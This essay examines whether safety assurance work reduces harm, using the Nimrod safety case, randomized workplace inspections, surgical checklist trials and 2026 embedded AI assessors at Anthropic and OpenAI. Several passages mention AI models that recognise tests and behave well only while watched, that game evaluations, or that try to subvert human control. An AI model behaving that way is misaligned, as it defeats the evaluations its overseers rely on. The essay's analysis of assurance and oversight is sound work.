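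These cases don't show how common probative blindness is, because Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which people's beliefs about safety had played a large part. Their working definition also has a flaw. It counts an activity as blind if people expected it to provide new information and it didn't change the organisation's beliefs, which may also be true of a sound test of a safe system. A better criterion is Bloomfield and Rushby's, that a dangerous system would have got a different result. Driving a car at dummies on a dark track meets that criterion, but the battery scan doesn't. A test of a chatbot doesn't meet the criterion if the chatbot can recognise the test and behave well until the test is over.

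### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review what had gone wrong. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

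According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article from the risk consultancy Risktec, the review found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. Pipes carrying very hot air ran close to fuel, and in-flight refuelling equipment gave the fuel another way to reach them. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

The people writing the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but weaker than it looked, because the last of the three flaws dated from 1989. When the team finished in 2005, the aircraft had been flying in its current form for only about 16 years. The assumption also defeated the purpose of the exercise, since a team that thought it already knew the answer only had to produce a document.

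The result was "paper safety". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise". The work wasn't rushed, and it cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to over £3 million. An outsider who judged the work by its length, its price or the number of companies involved would have seen little sign of a problem.

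Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's view that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. That is plausible because anyone could have inspected the pipes, although he knew where to look and the original team did not. One disaster can show that a safety case may fail completely, but we can't tell from it how often safety cases succeed, because successes don't lead to inquiries.

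### Inspections chosen by lottery

Researchers need to compare similar workplaces with and without safety work to find out whether it prevents harm. This is usually difficult because inspectors tend to go where there have been accidents. Inspected workplaces may look more dangerous than others, or appear to improve only because an unusually bad year is over.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some employers in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost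 jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

At inspected employers, the cost of injuries fell by more than the number of injuries, which suggests that employers hadn't merely learned to hide them. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide and cost the least, so hiding them should have reduced the number by more than the cost.

This is strong evidence that one kind of safety work can make people safer, but it doesn't show which part of the inspection was responsible. Inspectors looked at the workplace itself, and they could fine employers and order them to fix any problems. The employers may also have worried about a second visit. A regulator that only read the same employers' safety manuals might not have got the same result.

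### A checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

The surgical safety checklist is pure procedure. A surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and whether someone has given antibiotics. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) reported the results of trying it in eight hospitals in eight countries. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted one with three months afterwards.

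| | First trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the checklist's first trial. In Ontario they fell by about 8%, but this could have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range rules out a benefit as large as the first trial's, but not a worthwhile one. If the checklist cut deaths by 10%, it would have saved about 75 people in the three months studied in Ontario.

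The first trial may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, so any other improvement at those hospitals that year would have been credited to the checklist, and surgical teams may have taken more care because researchers were collecting data on them. But a better-designed study also found a large effect. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

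How hospitals introduced the checklist probably matters too. In the first trial, local teams trained the staff, and the researchers recorded whether surgical teams carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario didn't require formal training. Its hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but staff can tick every box without doing the checks. Ontario's patients were also already at lower risk, so there was less harm to prevent.

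The two studies can't show how much each of these explanations contributed, but they do show why a high compliance rate isn't enough. Ontario's count of completed checklists measured safety work, and Urbach and colleagues had to count deaths and complications to find out whether patients were safer.

### Is there similar evidence for AI?

There seems to be no evidence yet that process and assurance work makes AI systems safer. No well-known study from 2025 or 2026 links audits, documentation or evaluations to fewer incidents. The main papers on AMLAS, STPA for frontier AI and AI safety cases explain or demonstrate a method but don't compare how much harm occurs with and without it.

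AI developers can't get the missing evidence from other industries either. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) found "little to no work" on whether safety cases lead to safer systems, although almost every safety-critical industry uses them or something similar. It also complained that the theory behind STPA had not advanced since 2004, though many researchers had applied it. The debate over process evidence in aviation has the same cause, which is that people adopted the methods widely before anyone had compared them with alternatives.

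Safety work on AI may still have an effect even though studies are lacking. We don't need a randomised trial to believe that closing the open internet connection would have prevented the 2026 hacking incidents, because there were so few steps between the work and the harm. A model card involves more steps: it has to reach someone who understands it and then does something differently. The frameworks that developers publish under California's SB 53 involve even more. A legislator who judged the law by counting published frameworks would be repeating Ontario's measurement.

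A trial would be possible for some of this work, but it would have to be large. Suppose that incidents like those in the hacking tests happen once in 10,000 runs, about the most that Irregular's figure allows, and that a new check would halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000 runs,

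where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the check. If the researchers instead counted near misses that happened once in 100 runs, and the check halved those, about 4,700 runs per group would do. They would then need some reason to think that fewer near misses meant fewer real incidents. They would also have to use imitation outside systems, since nobody should leave out a check in order to see which companies get hacked.

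Regulators could copy the California study more directly with employers that use hiring software. There are thousands of these employers, while there are too few frontier developers for a useful randomized study. An agency could inspect some of the employers at random, then send matched pairs of applications to all of them, inspected or not. That would measure discrimination without relying on the employers' own reports.

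### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

If companies' own safety work is prone to false reassurance, an obvious remedy is to bring in assessors with no stake in the result. This may not be enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. In autumn 2026, the two best-known AI companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises, though the two companies set quite different terms.

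Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

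METR published its first results under high access in November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

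That public disagreement is a good sign, because a review that could only have agreed with Anthropic would have been blind in Rae and Alexander's sense. But readers can't check the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, but a company could use the same power to remove evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR's main protection was its right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgement.

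OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works on an agreed topic. Transluce, for instance, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

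Researchers outside the programme quickly complained about its limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

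The restrictions on conversation may matter more than the redactions. Assessors already know what a redaction hides and can say that it is missing, but they can't report a problem they never hear about. For the Nimrod, the useful information was in the aircraft and in earlier incident reports, and a reviewer who saw only the safety case would have had to guess that it existed.

Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Six of its staff were to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control during training, testing and use within the company. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research used this right in early December, saying that OpenAI had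 interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, speaking publicly did not get Apollo more access, but it let the public learn of the dispute within three weeks of the launch, instead of reading a clean report months later without knowing its limits.

Some critics doubt that assessors in this position are independent. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies a stricter standard, noting that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic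 is some evidence against the concern about social ties, but it doesn't address Anthropic's control over access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors, and California's inspectors didn't need an invitation either.

Even with legal power, the assessors would lack adequate methods. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may merely have learned to do well on the available tests, so even a fully independent assessor with full access could run them all and be wrongly reassured. A company could check for this weakness by planting a fault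 in a model and asking the assessors to find it. If they missed it, a clean report on the real model would be little evidence that it was safe.
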